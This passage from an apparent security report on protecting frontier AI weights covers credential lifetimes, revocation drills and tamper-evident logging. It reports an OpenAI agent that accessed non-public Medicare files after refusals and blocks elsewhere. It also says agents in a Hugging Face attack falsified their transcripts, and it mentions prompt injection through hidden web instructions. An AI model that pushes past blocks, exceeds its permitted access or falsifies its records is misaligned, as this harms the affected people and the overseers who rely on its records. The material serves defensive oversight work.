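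Short token lifetimes would not have helped, since the group could sign a new token whenever it wanted. Binding tokens to devices would probably not have stopped the group either, because a forger can bind a token to their own device. A better defence against forgery is for the issuer to record every token it creates, so that servers can reject any others. The board reported that Google uses this method as much as possible. However, the method requires a lookup for each token and doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

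Rotation also leaves old keys behind. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo, who co-wrote the NIST draft, advises companies to invalidate and destroy keys completely once they are out of use.

### The web's move to 47 days

Public websites are also moving to shorter certificates. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47. Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules in this forum. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the change, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it. The dates below come from Helme's *shorter certificates are coming*, and the exposures are calculated with the formulas above.

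| Certificate issued from | Maximum lifetime | Exposure if D is 14 days | Exposure if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 13.8 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 13.5 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 13.0 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 11.9 days | 23.5 days |

The schedule was still in place in July 2026, according to CA/Browser Forum (2026). It does little to limit the exposure from key thefts that a website discovers within two weeks, but it cuts the exposure from undiscovered thefts by almost 90%. This assumes that the website also changes its private key at each renewal, because otherwise a thief can use the old key with the new certificate, which is public.

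The forum argues that browsers enforce expiry very reliably, whereas withdrawing a certificate early depends on several parties acting in time. A certificate also describes the facts on the day of issue, and the longer it lasts, the more likely those facts are to have changed, such as who owns the domain.

TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority that abstained from the vote, considered the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic. It worried that websites without automatic renewal might give up encryption, as AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* reports. That concern is reasonable for the whole web but applies much less to an AI developer that controls every machine in its enclave. The web's rules don't cover an enclave's private certificates, so the developer can choose much shorter lifetimes.

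### What short lifetimes cost

The main drawback of short lifetimes is that programs depend more on the issuer. If programs renew their certificates halfway through a one-hour lifetime, an issuer failure starts to cut programs off after 30 minutes and reaches all of them within an hour. With 24-hour certificates, staff have at least 12 hours to repair the issuer before any program is cut off. A second issuer reduces this risk, but gives attackers another machine from which to steal a signing key.

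Renewing credentials can itself cause failures. SPIFFE's specification warns that programs may become unavailable if they miss updates or all reload at once, and suggests spreading updates out. Outages also pressure staff to relax the rules, as Microsoft did when it stopped rotating keys. A developer should therefore automate renewal and practise responding to issuer failures before shortening lifetimes.

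Expiry also depends on accurate clocks. A server whose clock is an hour slow accepts tokens for an hour too long, and an attacker who can set the clock back can use expired ones again. Servers often tolerate small differences between clocks, but a five-minute tolerance doubles the life of a five-minute token. An air-gapped network can't get the time from the internet, so it needs its own time sources, preferably several, so that operators can compare them to detect errors.

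The weight enclave also needs its own credential issuer. In SPIFFE, each trust domain (a group of systems under one issuing authority) has its own set of public keys. A program checks a certificate only against the keys of the domain named in the certificate, and rejects the certificate if it has no keys for that domain. If machines in the weight enclave have only the enclave's keys, someone who steals the outer network's signing key can't use it to log in to them. Microsoft's flaw was a failure of this kind of separation. The gateway between the two networks still has to recognise researchers on the outer network, but it can accept their credentials only for sending requests to the model.

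### Choosing lifetimes by role

Research computing is a useful comparison because its jobs can run unattended for a long time. Slides from AARC list the token lifetimes recommended by WLCG, the computing grid for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Access tokens should last 20 minutes, with a maximum of six hours, and refresh tokens should last ten days, with a maximum of 30. Ten days of unattended renewal would be too long for anything that can read frontier weights, but about 20 minutes is sensible for access tokens.

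The following lifetimes would be a reasonable starting point for a developer with a weight enclave:

| Holder | Lifetime | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian who approves a change to the key's release policy | One use, within five minutes | The action is rare, and a misused approval could expose the whole model |
| Administrator in the enclave | One hour, for one approved task | The administrator can ask again if the job takes longer |
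| Researcher on the outer network | 15 minutes, renewed for up to ten hours | The company can cut off access quickly without making people log in all day |
| Program that serves the model | 24 hours, bound to its machine | It has to keep running if the issuer fails for a few hours |
| AI agent | 15 minutes, renewed until the run ends | It acts quickly, and a program outside the sandbox can refuse to renew |
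| Outside evaluator | 15 minutes, renewed until the end of the working day | The developer doesn't control the evaluator's own computer |
| Issuer's signing key | 30 days | A thief could forge credentials for everyone who relies on the issuer |
| Emergency stop | One year, bound to a device | It can only stop a model or close a link, and has to work when the issuer is down |
| Accelerator's identity key | Life of the chip | The maker builds it into the hardware |

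The emergency credential's long life is a reasonable risk because a thief could use it to interrupt work but not to read any weights. The accelerator's identity key is more dangerous because it can help someone obtain the file's key, and the developer can't shorten the identity key's life. If either credential leaks, the developer has to withdraw it before it expires.

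## Revocation, and how to test it

Revocation makes a credential, device or software version unacceptable before it expires. It works only if every machine that checks them receives the revocation and enforces it.

| What the developer revokes | Who decides | How the news spreads | Who must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's access | Security staff | The login system disables the account | Every server the person can log in to, including those with open sessions |
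| A program's certificate | The developer's certificate authority | A revocation list, or a refusal to renew | Every program that accepts its connections |
| A device key | The chip maker, or the developer for its own register | The maker's status service, or a deletion from the register | Verifier, key service and other accelerators |
| A firmware version | The chip maker, or the developer's reviewers | New reference data, or a new approved list | Verifier |
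| A supplier's root key | The supplier, then each customer | A public warning and an update to every machine | Every machine that stores the root's public key |

Root keys are a special case because a certificate authority signs its revocation lists with them. A thief with the root key could sign a newer list that leaves out the revocation, so each machine has to delete its own copy of the root.

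Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to suspend a person's access when signs of an insider threat appear. Their draft doesn't yet set a rule or a test for revoking certificates or device keys.

### Lists, status checks and expiry

A certificate authority can publish a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates it has cancelled. Machines download the list and refuse any certificate on it. Authorities typically issue a new list every 24 to 72 hours, according to *zk-X509* (2026), so a certificate revoked just after publication may keep working for up to three days.

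With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a machine instead queries a server about one certificate. The server signs a reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", as *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) explains. The reply can be more recent than a revocation list, but the machine must be online to get it. A website can also fetch the reply in advance and send it with its certificate, which is called stapling.

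Short lifetimes can replace both methods. *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (2025) proposes that websites give the companies delivering their content permissions that expire after hours or days without any announcement. Expiry works for tokens, but not for an accelerator's permanent identity key.

A developer that controls every machine can also send revocations to all of them. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes a design for mobile networks in which certificates are numbered consecutively. The authority sends every program a list of revoked ranges, and the programs check certificates against it locally. The list goes out with the next scheduled update, so a program that misses the update still accepts the revoked certificates.

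Revoking a device can be simpler in a weight enclave. If the key service accepts only devices on the developer's own register, the developer can revoke one by deleting its entry.

### Failing open and failing closed

If a machine can't check whether a certificate has been revoked, it can accept the certificate anyway (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Most browsers fail open when an OCSP server doesn't answer, according to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025). An attacker who has stolen a certificate and can block the OCSP server can therefore keep using the certificate after its owner revokes it.

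Browser makers' choice is understandable, because a certificate is probably fine even when the server doesn't answer, and refusing it would break a working website. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites a measurement that only 1.29 percent of web certificates were revoked when there was no mass revocation. But this reasoning assumes that the server's failure to answer is an accident, and someone with a revoked certificate has a good reason to cause it.

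The status services have also been unreliable. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) cites a three-month study in which only 86.1 percent of revocation list addresses were available, and another study in which servers that supported stapling served only 3 percent of certificates. Later researchers concluded that OCSP servers were not reliable enough to make stapling compulsory. These figures are old, but they help explain why browsers fail open.

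Even a reliable status service causes some downtime in a program that fails closed. If the program depends on three services that each work 99.9 percent of the time, it will be unavailable for about 26 hours a year. Staff hear about an outage within minutes, but nobody complains when a server accepts a revoked certificate. Over time, this difference pushes systems built for availability towards failing open.

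The web has since begun to move away from online checks. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each request showed the authority which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The service also took considerable resources to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. The web host WordPress VIP announced a similar withdrawal in *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025). Browsers now check compressed lists locally, according to *Atlas* (2026), which applies the same method to connected devices.

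These reasons don't carry over well to a weight enclave. The developer runs both sides of the check, so it loses no privacy, and it serves thousands of machines rather than the whole web. It can fail closed when a machine asks for the key to the one-terabyte weight file, because such requests are rare. A model that is already running can continue for a limited time without fresh status. An emergency stop shouldn't depend on a status check.

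### How chip makers withdraw firmware and keys

When Intel fixes a flaw in its TEEs, it publishes new reference data, which a verifier uses to decide whether a processor is up to date. A verifier can ask for the "early" data straight away or wait 12 months for the "standard" data. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives these dates:

| Intel's update | Early enforcement | Standard enforcement |
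|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

The default is "standard", according to an Intel forum moderator (Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*). A key service that uses the default can therefore send keys to processors with a flaw for a year after Intel discloses it. A developer protecting frontier weights should choose "early".

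Intel delays marking unpatched machines as out of date because doing so immediately could cause a service to lose a large share of its users, according to Intel's *SGX Attestation Technical Details*. The early data can also be wrong. In May 2025, it listed a firmware update as required for some machines that needed only a lighter fix (Scott_R_Intel, in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*). Some fixes can load while a machine is running, but others require a full restart, which is a bigger problem for a long training run.

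NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes the company's online status service for its devices' identity certificates. If an accelerator's chain contains a revoked certificate, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the customer stop using the device or software and get a replacement. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a certificate can also be "on hold", which produces a warning. The developer has to decide in advance whether its key service should refuse to release keys when it receives that warning.

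An air-gapped enclave can't reach NVIDIA's service. Intel's *GPU Attestation* notes that even a verifier running locally gets certificate status and approved firmware values from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that stores this information on the customer's premises. But if staff carry updates into the enclave once a week, a revocation could take up to seven days to arrive.

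Failing closed can also shut out working hardware. NVIDIA can repair an accelerator by permanently switching off a faulty part of its memory, but it warns that the repaired accelerator may then fail attestation because some older drivers don't recognise the change. Staff need a way to investigate such a refusal without overriding the check.

### How slowly customers get the fixes

A chip maker's fix often reaches customers through the companies that build their computers. In *SoK*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues examined about 173,000 processor updates from six of these companies to measure how long each took to offer fixes for six flaws in Intel's SGX. The typical delay ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 at Lenovo, and the median company took 52 days. These delays cover only the time until fixes became available, so customers would have installed them later still.

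Intel was also slow to withdraw trust. It disclosed another set of flaws on 9 August 2022, but affected machines still had trusted status two months later. Intel planned to withdraw that status by March 2023. After the researchers reported their findings, it brought the deadline forward to November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

The researchers used this gap to attack Secret Network, the blockchain the WireTap team later targeted. They registered a vulnerable server, passed attestation and extracted a master secret that the network had never changed. Withdrawing trust from the server would not have undone the leak, because an attacker could have kept the secret and used it elsewhere. After a similar theft, an AI developer would have to withdraw trust from the server and encrypt its weights under a new key, although this wouldn't protect any encrypted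 copy the thief already had.

PowerDVD, a program that plays protected films, accepted machines that Intel had marked as out of date. Its maker presumably didn't want to turn away customers with unpatched computers. A developer that owns its enclave has less excuse for accepting outdated machines, since it can install updates itself and keep spare machines to test them on.

### Adding up the delay

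The time from theft to the last use of a revoked credential is a sum of five delays:

T = detection + decision + publication + cached status + running sessions

Detection can take weeks, as it did with the key that contractors used to reach Anthropic's models. The other four are easier to measure in a drill. These figures are illustrative:

| Delay after detection | Time | What would shorten it |
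|---|---|---|
| Decision | 30 minutes | Letting one person suspend access |
| Publication | 10 minutes | Pushing the news to every machine |
| Cached status | 1 hour | Storing status for a shorter time |
| Running sessions | 8 hours | Ending sessions when revocation happens |
| Total | 9 hours 40 minutes | |

The last two delays add up because an attacker can open a new session just before the cached status expires. That session then lasts another eight hours if the server checks the credential only at the start.

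Cutting the cache time from an hour to five minutes would save 55 minutes, while ending open sessions at revocation would save up to eight hours, so publishing lists more often is a poor first step for this developer. But if machines refreshed the revocation list only every 72 hours, the total would be 80 hours 40 minutes, and the cache would be the bigger problem.

An attacker could take about 435 megabytes, or 0.04 percent of the weight file, in 9 hours 40 minutes over a link capped at 100 kilobits per second. Over a 10-gigabit link, they could take the whole file before staff had decided what to do, so whoever first suspects a theft should close the link without waiting for that decision.

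### A test plan

A developer can test revocation without risking its real weights. It needs a decoy file of random data that is subject to the same rules as the weights, a few spare accelerators, and a small copy of the enclave for the riskier tests.

Staff can test revocation with a decoy credential that opens only a decoy file. A script uses the credential to try to log in to every server every ten seconds, and also keeps one session open on each server. Staff then revoke the credential, and the script records the last login that each server accepts and when each open session ends.

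The script should cover every server, because if one server in 200 has an old revocation list, a sample of 20 has only a 10 percent chance of including it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a lab test in which a login server kept using an old list because it loaded the list only at startup. The server would accept a revoked certificate until someone restarted it, even if they had reloaded its settings. Staff who checked only that the new list had arrived would have missed the fault.

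**Staff block the connection to the status service** and request the decoy file's key. The key service may use a recent stored answer, but must refuse the request once that answer is too old. Staff repeat the test with an "unknown" reply, and again with an old "good" reply that the status service signed before the revocation. The emergency stop must work throughout.

The test for **withdrawing a firmware version** starts with a spare accelerator obtaining the decoy file's key while running an older, approved version. Otherwise, a later refusal might be due to some other fault. Reviewers then remove that version from the approved list, and the accelerator requests the key again. The key service should refuse and raise an alert. After staff update the firmware, the accelerator should get the key, but it should lose access again if someone reinstalls the old version.

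**Revocation tests should include machines that already hold decrypted weights.** Revoking an accelerator's identity key stops it from getting the weights' decryption key again, but leaves both that key and the weights in its memory. To test this case, staff load a model with random weights onto a spare server and revoke its accelerators. The other accelerators should close their connections to the server, and the gateway should stop sending it requests. A controller outside the server should then cut its power, which clears the accelerators' memory. Asking the server's own software to wipe the memory is less reliable, because a compromised machine can falsely report that it did.

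**Staff should rehearse the loss of a root key.** They should practise for both a destroyed key, which leaves nobody able to issue certificates, and a stolen one, which lets the thief issue them. In the copy of the enclave, they switch to a backup root, reissue certificates, re-sign the approved list and delete the old root from every machine. They then confirm that a certificate issued under the old root no longer works. The machines should already have the backup root's public key, while its private key stays offline.

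A chip maker's root key is harder to replace. Anyone who verifies an attestation from an Intel processor ultimately relies on one root key, according to Fortanix's *Act Now Recent Security Changes to Intel Remote Attestation*. The rehearsal should therefore include a period when the developer can't rely on the chip maker's signatures and has to identify machines using its own register and secrets it installed itself.

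The following limits would be a reasonable start, measured from the moment of revocation unless the table states otherwise:

| Test | The developer passes if | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy credential | Every server refuses new logins within five minutes and ends open sessions within 15 | Weekly, and after changes to login software |
| Status service | The key service releases no key once its stored status is five minutes old, and the emergency stop works | Monthly in the copy, twice a year in the real enclave |
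| Firmware version | The key service refuses the old version within five minutes and accepts the updated accelerator | Monthly, and with each firmware release |
| Decrypted weights | Other machines drop the server within five minutes, and it loses power within 15 | Every three months |
| Root key | Every machine rejects the old root within 24 hours of the simulated loss, and the model loads under the new one | Yearly |

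A single server that misses its limit should count as a failure, since an attacker needs only one. If the developer meets these limits and still takes 30 minutes to decide, the delay after detection falls from 9 hours 40 minutes to 45 minutes.

The script can't test the decision to revoke, so every three months the developer should send on-call staff an unannounced mock report of a stolen credential and time their response. This stage failed at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

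### When revocation would stop a training run

If a chip maker lost a key that it had used to sign the identity certificates of all 10,000 accelerators in a training cluster, revoking that key would make every accelerator fail attestation at once. Similarly, revoking a large web certificate authority can break so many websites that people hesitate to do it. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* tries to solve this "too-big-to-be-revoked" problem.

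If each accelerator costs $3 an hour, stopping the cluster for two days wastes $1.44 million. If a theft would do $200 million of damage, roughly the reported training cost of Gemini Ultra, stopping is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 0.7 percentage points. These figures are rough, and training cost may understate the harm to other people if a dangerous model leaks.

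Whether the developer has to stop immediately depends mainly on what the attacker can do. A stolen signing key lets them invent new accelerators, but doesn't give them control of those already in locked racks. The developer could respond as follows:

1. Stop all key releases, admit no new devices and cut outgoing traffic to the minimum.
2. Check every accelerator against the register, and check the separate secret in its server if staff installed one.
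3. Let the run continue on machines that pass, with a fixed deadline of perhaps 72 hours.
4. Save an encrypted copy of the model's progress, then replace the accelerators' identities before the deadline.

The fourth step may be impossible if the identity key is permanent and the maker can't issue a new certificate for it. NVIDIA's advice to get a replacement is sensible for one accelerator, but replacing 10,000 could take months. The developer might then have to accept revoked certificates, but only from registered machines that also pass its own check. This would leave the revocation incomplete, so custodians should approve the exception in writing and set an end date.

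A firmware flaw that lets an attacker take over running accelerators is more serious, because the developer can't use the register to distinguish healthy machines from compromised ones. The developer should stop the run if an attacker could plausibly reach the flaw. If only someone with physical access could exploit it, and the racks are well guarded, the developer could update the accelerators in groups. With 500 spares and two hours per group, updating all 10,000 would take about 40 hours.

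Developers can make this situation less likely when they buy accelerators by asking the maker to sign certificates in small batches, each with a different key, and to provide a way to reissue them. If each key covers 500 accelerators, losing a key affects 5 percent of the cluster, which the spares could replace. Custodians should also agree beforehand on the conditions for stopping a run, because the people responsible for an idle cluster will be under great pressure to restart it.

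## Attributable logging: who did what, and can the record be trusted

To revoke a stolen credential, a developer must first work out which one the thief used. It relies on logs, the records that computers keep of what happens on them. An attributable log ties each action to one accountable person, device or AI agent, and shows whether anyone has since altered the record. It needs four properties, and a log can have any three without the fourth.

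| Property | Meaning | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Each entry identifies who or what acted | Five engineers share the account in the entry |
| Completeness | Every relevant action has an entry | Nobody turned on logging for one storage server |
| Integrity | Nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed | An administrator deletes the line about a copied file |
| Timely review | A person or program checks entries soon enough to act | Nobody looks at the entry about a theft for two months |

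### An intact log that identifies nobody

Suppose five engineers share the password to a service account called "loader", which they use to move the one-terabyte weight file from storage to the accelerators. At 02:14 the log records that "loader" sent the whole file to an unregistered machine, and an alarm goes off within a minute. The entry is accurate and nobody has altered it, but it doesn't show whether one of the engineers sent the file or an intruder used a stolen password. Better protection against tampering would not help identify the sender.

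The remedy is for each engineer to log in under their own name and then ask to use "loader" for one task, so the log can record both the engineer and the account.

Organisations that share IT services can also have trouble telling their activity apart. In 2023 someone asked Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet how often its devices had visited openai.com. The department shares its IT services with other bodies and could not readily separate its own traffic from theirs, so it gave a combined figure.

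### People, devices and agents

A log entry identifies a credential, which someone other than its owner may have used. The best evidence that a particular person made a request is a signature on it from their own hardware key. A server's administrator could invent a record of who was logged in, but can't produce that signature without the person's key.

Malware on the person's computer could still misuse the key, so investigators should compare the log with other records. If the log shows an engineer approving a key release from a terminal in the enclave 20 minutes after the door system recorded her leaving, someone else may have used her key.

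For a device, the entry needs a signature from its identity key and its place in the developer's register.

AI agents are harder to identify because many copies of one model can run at once, each for a few minutes and on someone else's behalf. A log entry should therefore identify the model, the run, the individual agent and the person accountable for it.

That person may be several steps away. Suppose an engineer named Dana asks agent A to find out why loading is slow. Agent A starts agent B, which uses a tool to read the storage server's statistics. RFC 8693 (2020), an internet standard for exchanging one access token for another, lets a token carry this chain of delegation:

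1. Dana logs in, and the credential issuer gives agent A a token that lists Dana as the subject and agent A as the actor.
2. Agent B sends the issuer agent A's token together with its own credential.
3. The issuer checks that agent A may delegate the task. It then signs a new token with Dana as the subject, agent B as the current actor and agent A as the previous one.
4. Agent B presents this token to the tool, which checks the signature and copies the whole chain into the log.

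The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token lists only Dana. The log would then look the same whether Dana or her agent had acted, so a developer should forbid impersonation for agents. When a token does list previous actors, their names are only for investigators, and the standard requires tools to ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request.

A delegation chain shows who started the work, but not who intended the result. If agent B reads a web page with hidden instructions and follows them, the chain still leads to Dana. To find the cause, an investigator needs the text the agent read before it acted.

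The tool, or a gateway outside the sandbox, should log what it receives. The agent should not write the log itself, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their transcripts.

### Hash chains

A developer can make alterations visible by linking each entry to all the earlier ones. If E<sub>n</sub> is the nth entry, the log server computes:

C<sub>n</sub> = H(C<sub>n−1</sub> ‖ E<sub>n</sub>)

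As in measured boot, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. In a log with eight entries, changing the third one changes C<sub>3</sub>, which changes C<sub>4</sub>, and so on up to C<sub>8</sub>. Anyone who saved the original C<sub>8</sub> can tell that the log has changed.

However, an administrator who changes the third entry can recompute the rest of the chain in a fraction of a second. The chain is therefore useful only if someone outside the administrator's control has a copy of a recent value.

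Hash chains are also slow to check. To prove that an entry belongs to the chain, the log server has to supply every later entry. In a log of a billion entries, that is half a billion on average. Even if the chain used a 32-byte hash in place of each entry, the proof would be 16 gigabytes.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much smaller by combining hashes in pairs. For eight entries, the log server first computes h<sub>1</sub> = H(E<sub>1</sub>), h<sub>2</sub> = H(E<sub>2</sub>) and so on. It then works upwards:

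| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>4</sub>, h<sub>5</sub>, h<sub>6</sub>, h<sub>7</sub>, h<sub>8</sub> |
| Pairs | h<sub>12</sub> = H(h<sub>1</sub> ‖ h<sub>2</sub>), and likewise h<sub>34</sub>, h<sub>56</sub>, h<sub>78</sub> |
| Fours | h<sub>1234</sub> = H(h<sub>12</sub> ‖ h<sub>34</sub>), and likewise h<sub>5678</sub> |
| Root | H(h<sub>1234</sub> ‖ h<sub>5678</sub>) |

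The server signs the root together with the number of entries. Suppose an auditor has this root and wants to check the third entry. The server sends the entry and three hashes, h<sub>4</sub>, h<sub>12</sub> and h<sub>5678</sub>. The auditor then:

1. hashes the entry to get h<sub>3</sub>
2. combines h<sub>3</sub> with h<sub>4</sub> to get h<sub>34</sub>
3. combines h<sub>12</sub> with h<sub>34</sub> to get h<sub>1234</sub>
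4. combines h<sub>1234</sub> with h<sub>5678</sub> and compares the result with the root.

If anyone has changed the entry, the result will not match. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a billion entries need about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The auditor doesn't need to see the other entries, so a developer can prove one event to an outside evaluator and keep the rest of the log confidential.

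### Different logs for different readers

An auditor who saved an earlier root can also check that the log has only grown since then. Say the saved root covers six entries and the new one covers eight. The server sends h<sub>1234</sub>, h<sub>56</sub> and h<sub>78</sub>, which is called a consistency proof, and the auditor computes both roots:

Old root = H(h<sub>1234</sub> ‖ h<sub>56</sub>)

New root = H(h<sub>1234</sub> ‖ H(h<sub>56</sub> ‖ h<sub>78</sub>))

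If both results match, the first six entries are the same in both versions.

This does not stop an operator from keeping two logs. The operator could give the security team a tree that includes a theft and give an investigator one that omits it. Both would receive valid proofs, because each checks new roots only against earlier roots from the same tree. They would discover that the logs differ only by comparing roots with each other.

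Outside witnesses can compare the log's roots on readers' behalf. A witness signs a root only if it is consistent with the last one the witness signed, and readers reject roots without enough signatures. If readers require signatures from three of five witnesses, two conflicting roots need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must have signed both. Requiring four of five means at least three witnesses would have to cheat, but readers will then reject any new root published while two witnesses are offline.

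The largest deployed system of this kind is Certificate Transparency. Google engineers designed it after an intruder in 2011 obtained false certificates for Google and other websites from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates that come without signed promises from log operators to include them. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2015 Google found one for google.com that a Symantec subsidiary had issued without permission.

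Certificate Transparency makes false certificates visible but doesn't prevent them, and a log operator typically has up to 24 hours to add a certificate after promising to include it. It also doesn't fully protect against an operator showing different versions of a log to different users, because browsers don't routinely compare log roots with each other. Chrome reduces this risk by requiring promises of inclusion from at least two log operators.

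A weight enclave can't publish its log for anyone to search, so it depends more on appointed witnesses. They need only the roots and consistency proofs, which reveal almost nothing about the entries.

### What to record when the weights load

For the one-terabyte file, the developer should record at least these events:

| Event | What the entry should include | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
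| Change to the release policy | Old and new policy, and three custodians' signatures | Hardware security module |
| Change to the approved software list | Software hashes and both reviewers' signatures | Verifier |
| Request for the file's key | The accelerator, its rack, its attestation, and the result of each check | Key service |
| Transfer of the file | Program, person behind it, destination and number of bytes | Storage server |
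| Administrator's session | Person, device, approved task and commands | Login gateway |
| Data leaving the enclave | Destination and number of bytes | Device that enforces the cap |
| Entry to the room, or removal of a drive | Everyone present, and the drive's serial number | Door system and guards |
| Change to the logging itself | Person, old setting and new setting | Log server |

The key service should log refusals too, because an intruder who is still looking for a way in will probably cause some.

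Comparing records from separate sources helps find missing log entries. If the storage server's log shows 1 terabyte sent but the network switches counted 1.167 terabytes, someone may have copied one accelerator's share of the model (0.167 terabytes) without leaving an entry.

Model evaluations need similar records. Bicakci proposes one for AI systems that assess grant applications. A TEE signs a timestamped bundle that links hashes of the input, the model and the scoring rules to the output, and a tamper-evident log outside the TEE keeps a record for auditors. Evaluators could use the same format to prove which weights they tested. Bicakci emphasises that such a record does not show that the result was right.

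The log server should have its own administrators, who have no access to the weights. Enclave machines would send it entries over a one-way link, so the enclave's administrators could add entries but not edit or delete them.

However, the log server should stay within the enclave's outer boundary. If the enclave sent 1,000 entries a second, at 500 bytes each, to a server outside it, an intruder could disguise weights as log entries and move the whole terabyte out in about 23 days. Only the roots and proofs need to leave. The roots and proofs for a billion entries fit into one printed QR code, which staff could carry to an outside witness once a day.

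A logging failure should be handled like a failed status check. The key service should stop releasing keys, but a model that is already running can continue for about an hour and store its log entries locally.

### NIST's audit controls and the gap in the SL5 draft

The first version of the SL5 draft has no section on auditing. Thiergart and colleagues leave auditing to the government baselines that the full standard will build on. These include Impact Level 6 (IL6), the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information, and the strictest rules of FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. The draft does require tamper-evident logging of attestation checks and a log of everything escorted visitors do in a Red Zone.

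The baselines take their controls from NIST. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* lists 56 NIST audit controls and enhancements, which cover all four properties:

| Property | What the controls require |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Entries with the type, time, place, source and outcome of an event, and the identities involved |
| Completeness | A justified list of events to record, alerts when logging fails, and one combined trail with matching times |
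| Integrity | Protection against changes and deletion, cryptographic checks, and storage on a physically separate system |
| Timely review | Regular analysis for unusual activity, including comparison with records of physical access |

One control requires "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed certain actions. An AI agent acting for a person is such a process, so the control covers delegation in principle, but it does not specify how to record the delegation.

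NIST lets each organisation set most of the numbers in its logging controls, including how often to review logs and how long to keep them. Two companies can therefore follow the same control and differ greatly in how soon they notice a theft.

Some of the best protections against a dishonest administrator are also optional. Even FedRAMP's broadest class omits write-once storage, a log server with a different operating system, and two-person approval for deleting entries. The other baselines may add some of these. An unofficial list, myctrl.tools' *AU Audit and Accountability*, shows that IL6 includes real-time alerts when logging fails. But an AI company that wants these protections should specify them itself, since it can't assume the baselines will.

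### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending retrieved non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent did not have the usual public safeguards. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another government body. OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct the incident but only learned of it in August.

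| Date in Canberra | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for public tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
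| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review billions of earlier runs. It was examining about 50 petabytes of data, 50,000 times the size of the weight file in the running example. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the work used around 7,000 processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* says the review goes back to November 2025. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it would probably never have found the breach.

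The Australian government had not noticed the breach either. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it might have remained undiscovered without the company's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

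A simpler check that counted refused requests and paused any run with too many might have caught it much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese said the portal's blocks kept telling the agent "no". The check would have to be very precise, because even one false alarm per million runs would leave staff with 1,000 alarms to check across a billion runs.

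Outsiders still can't determine exactly what the agent did. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the website directed visitors to a data source that required no login, so the agent might have just followed the site's own directions. When he wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

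OpenAI's email, which later became public, weakens that explanation. In it, the company said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and had created and read back a small test file, which goes well beyond opening an unprotected page. But the email is OpenAI's own account, and the logs would be better evidence.

Australia plans to require AI companies to report such incidents immediately, under a law the government intends to introduce in 2027, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The requirement would shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI hadn't yet found the incident.

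Hugging Face's own records of the July attack against it did not identify the attacker. OpenAI's transcripts let outside investigators reconstruct much of what the agents did, but the investigators had to rely on OpenAI to supply all the transcripts. If outside witnesses had signed the root of a log of every transcript, the investigators could have compared the number they received with the number in the log.

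### Logs as a target

Detailed logs can help an attacker because they show who holds the keys, when guards change and which checks fail most often. A developer that collects these logs in one place, together with the transcripts of hacking tests, gives attackers something to steal besides the model weights.

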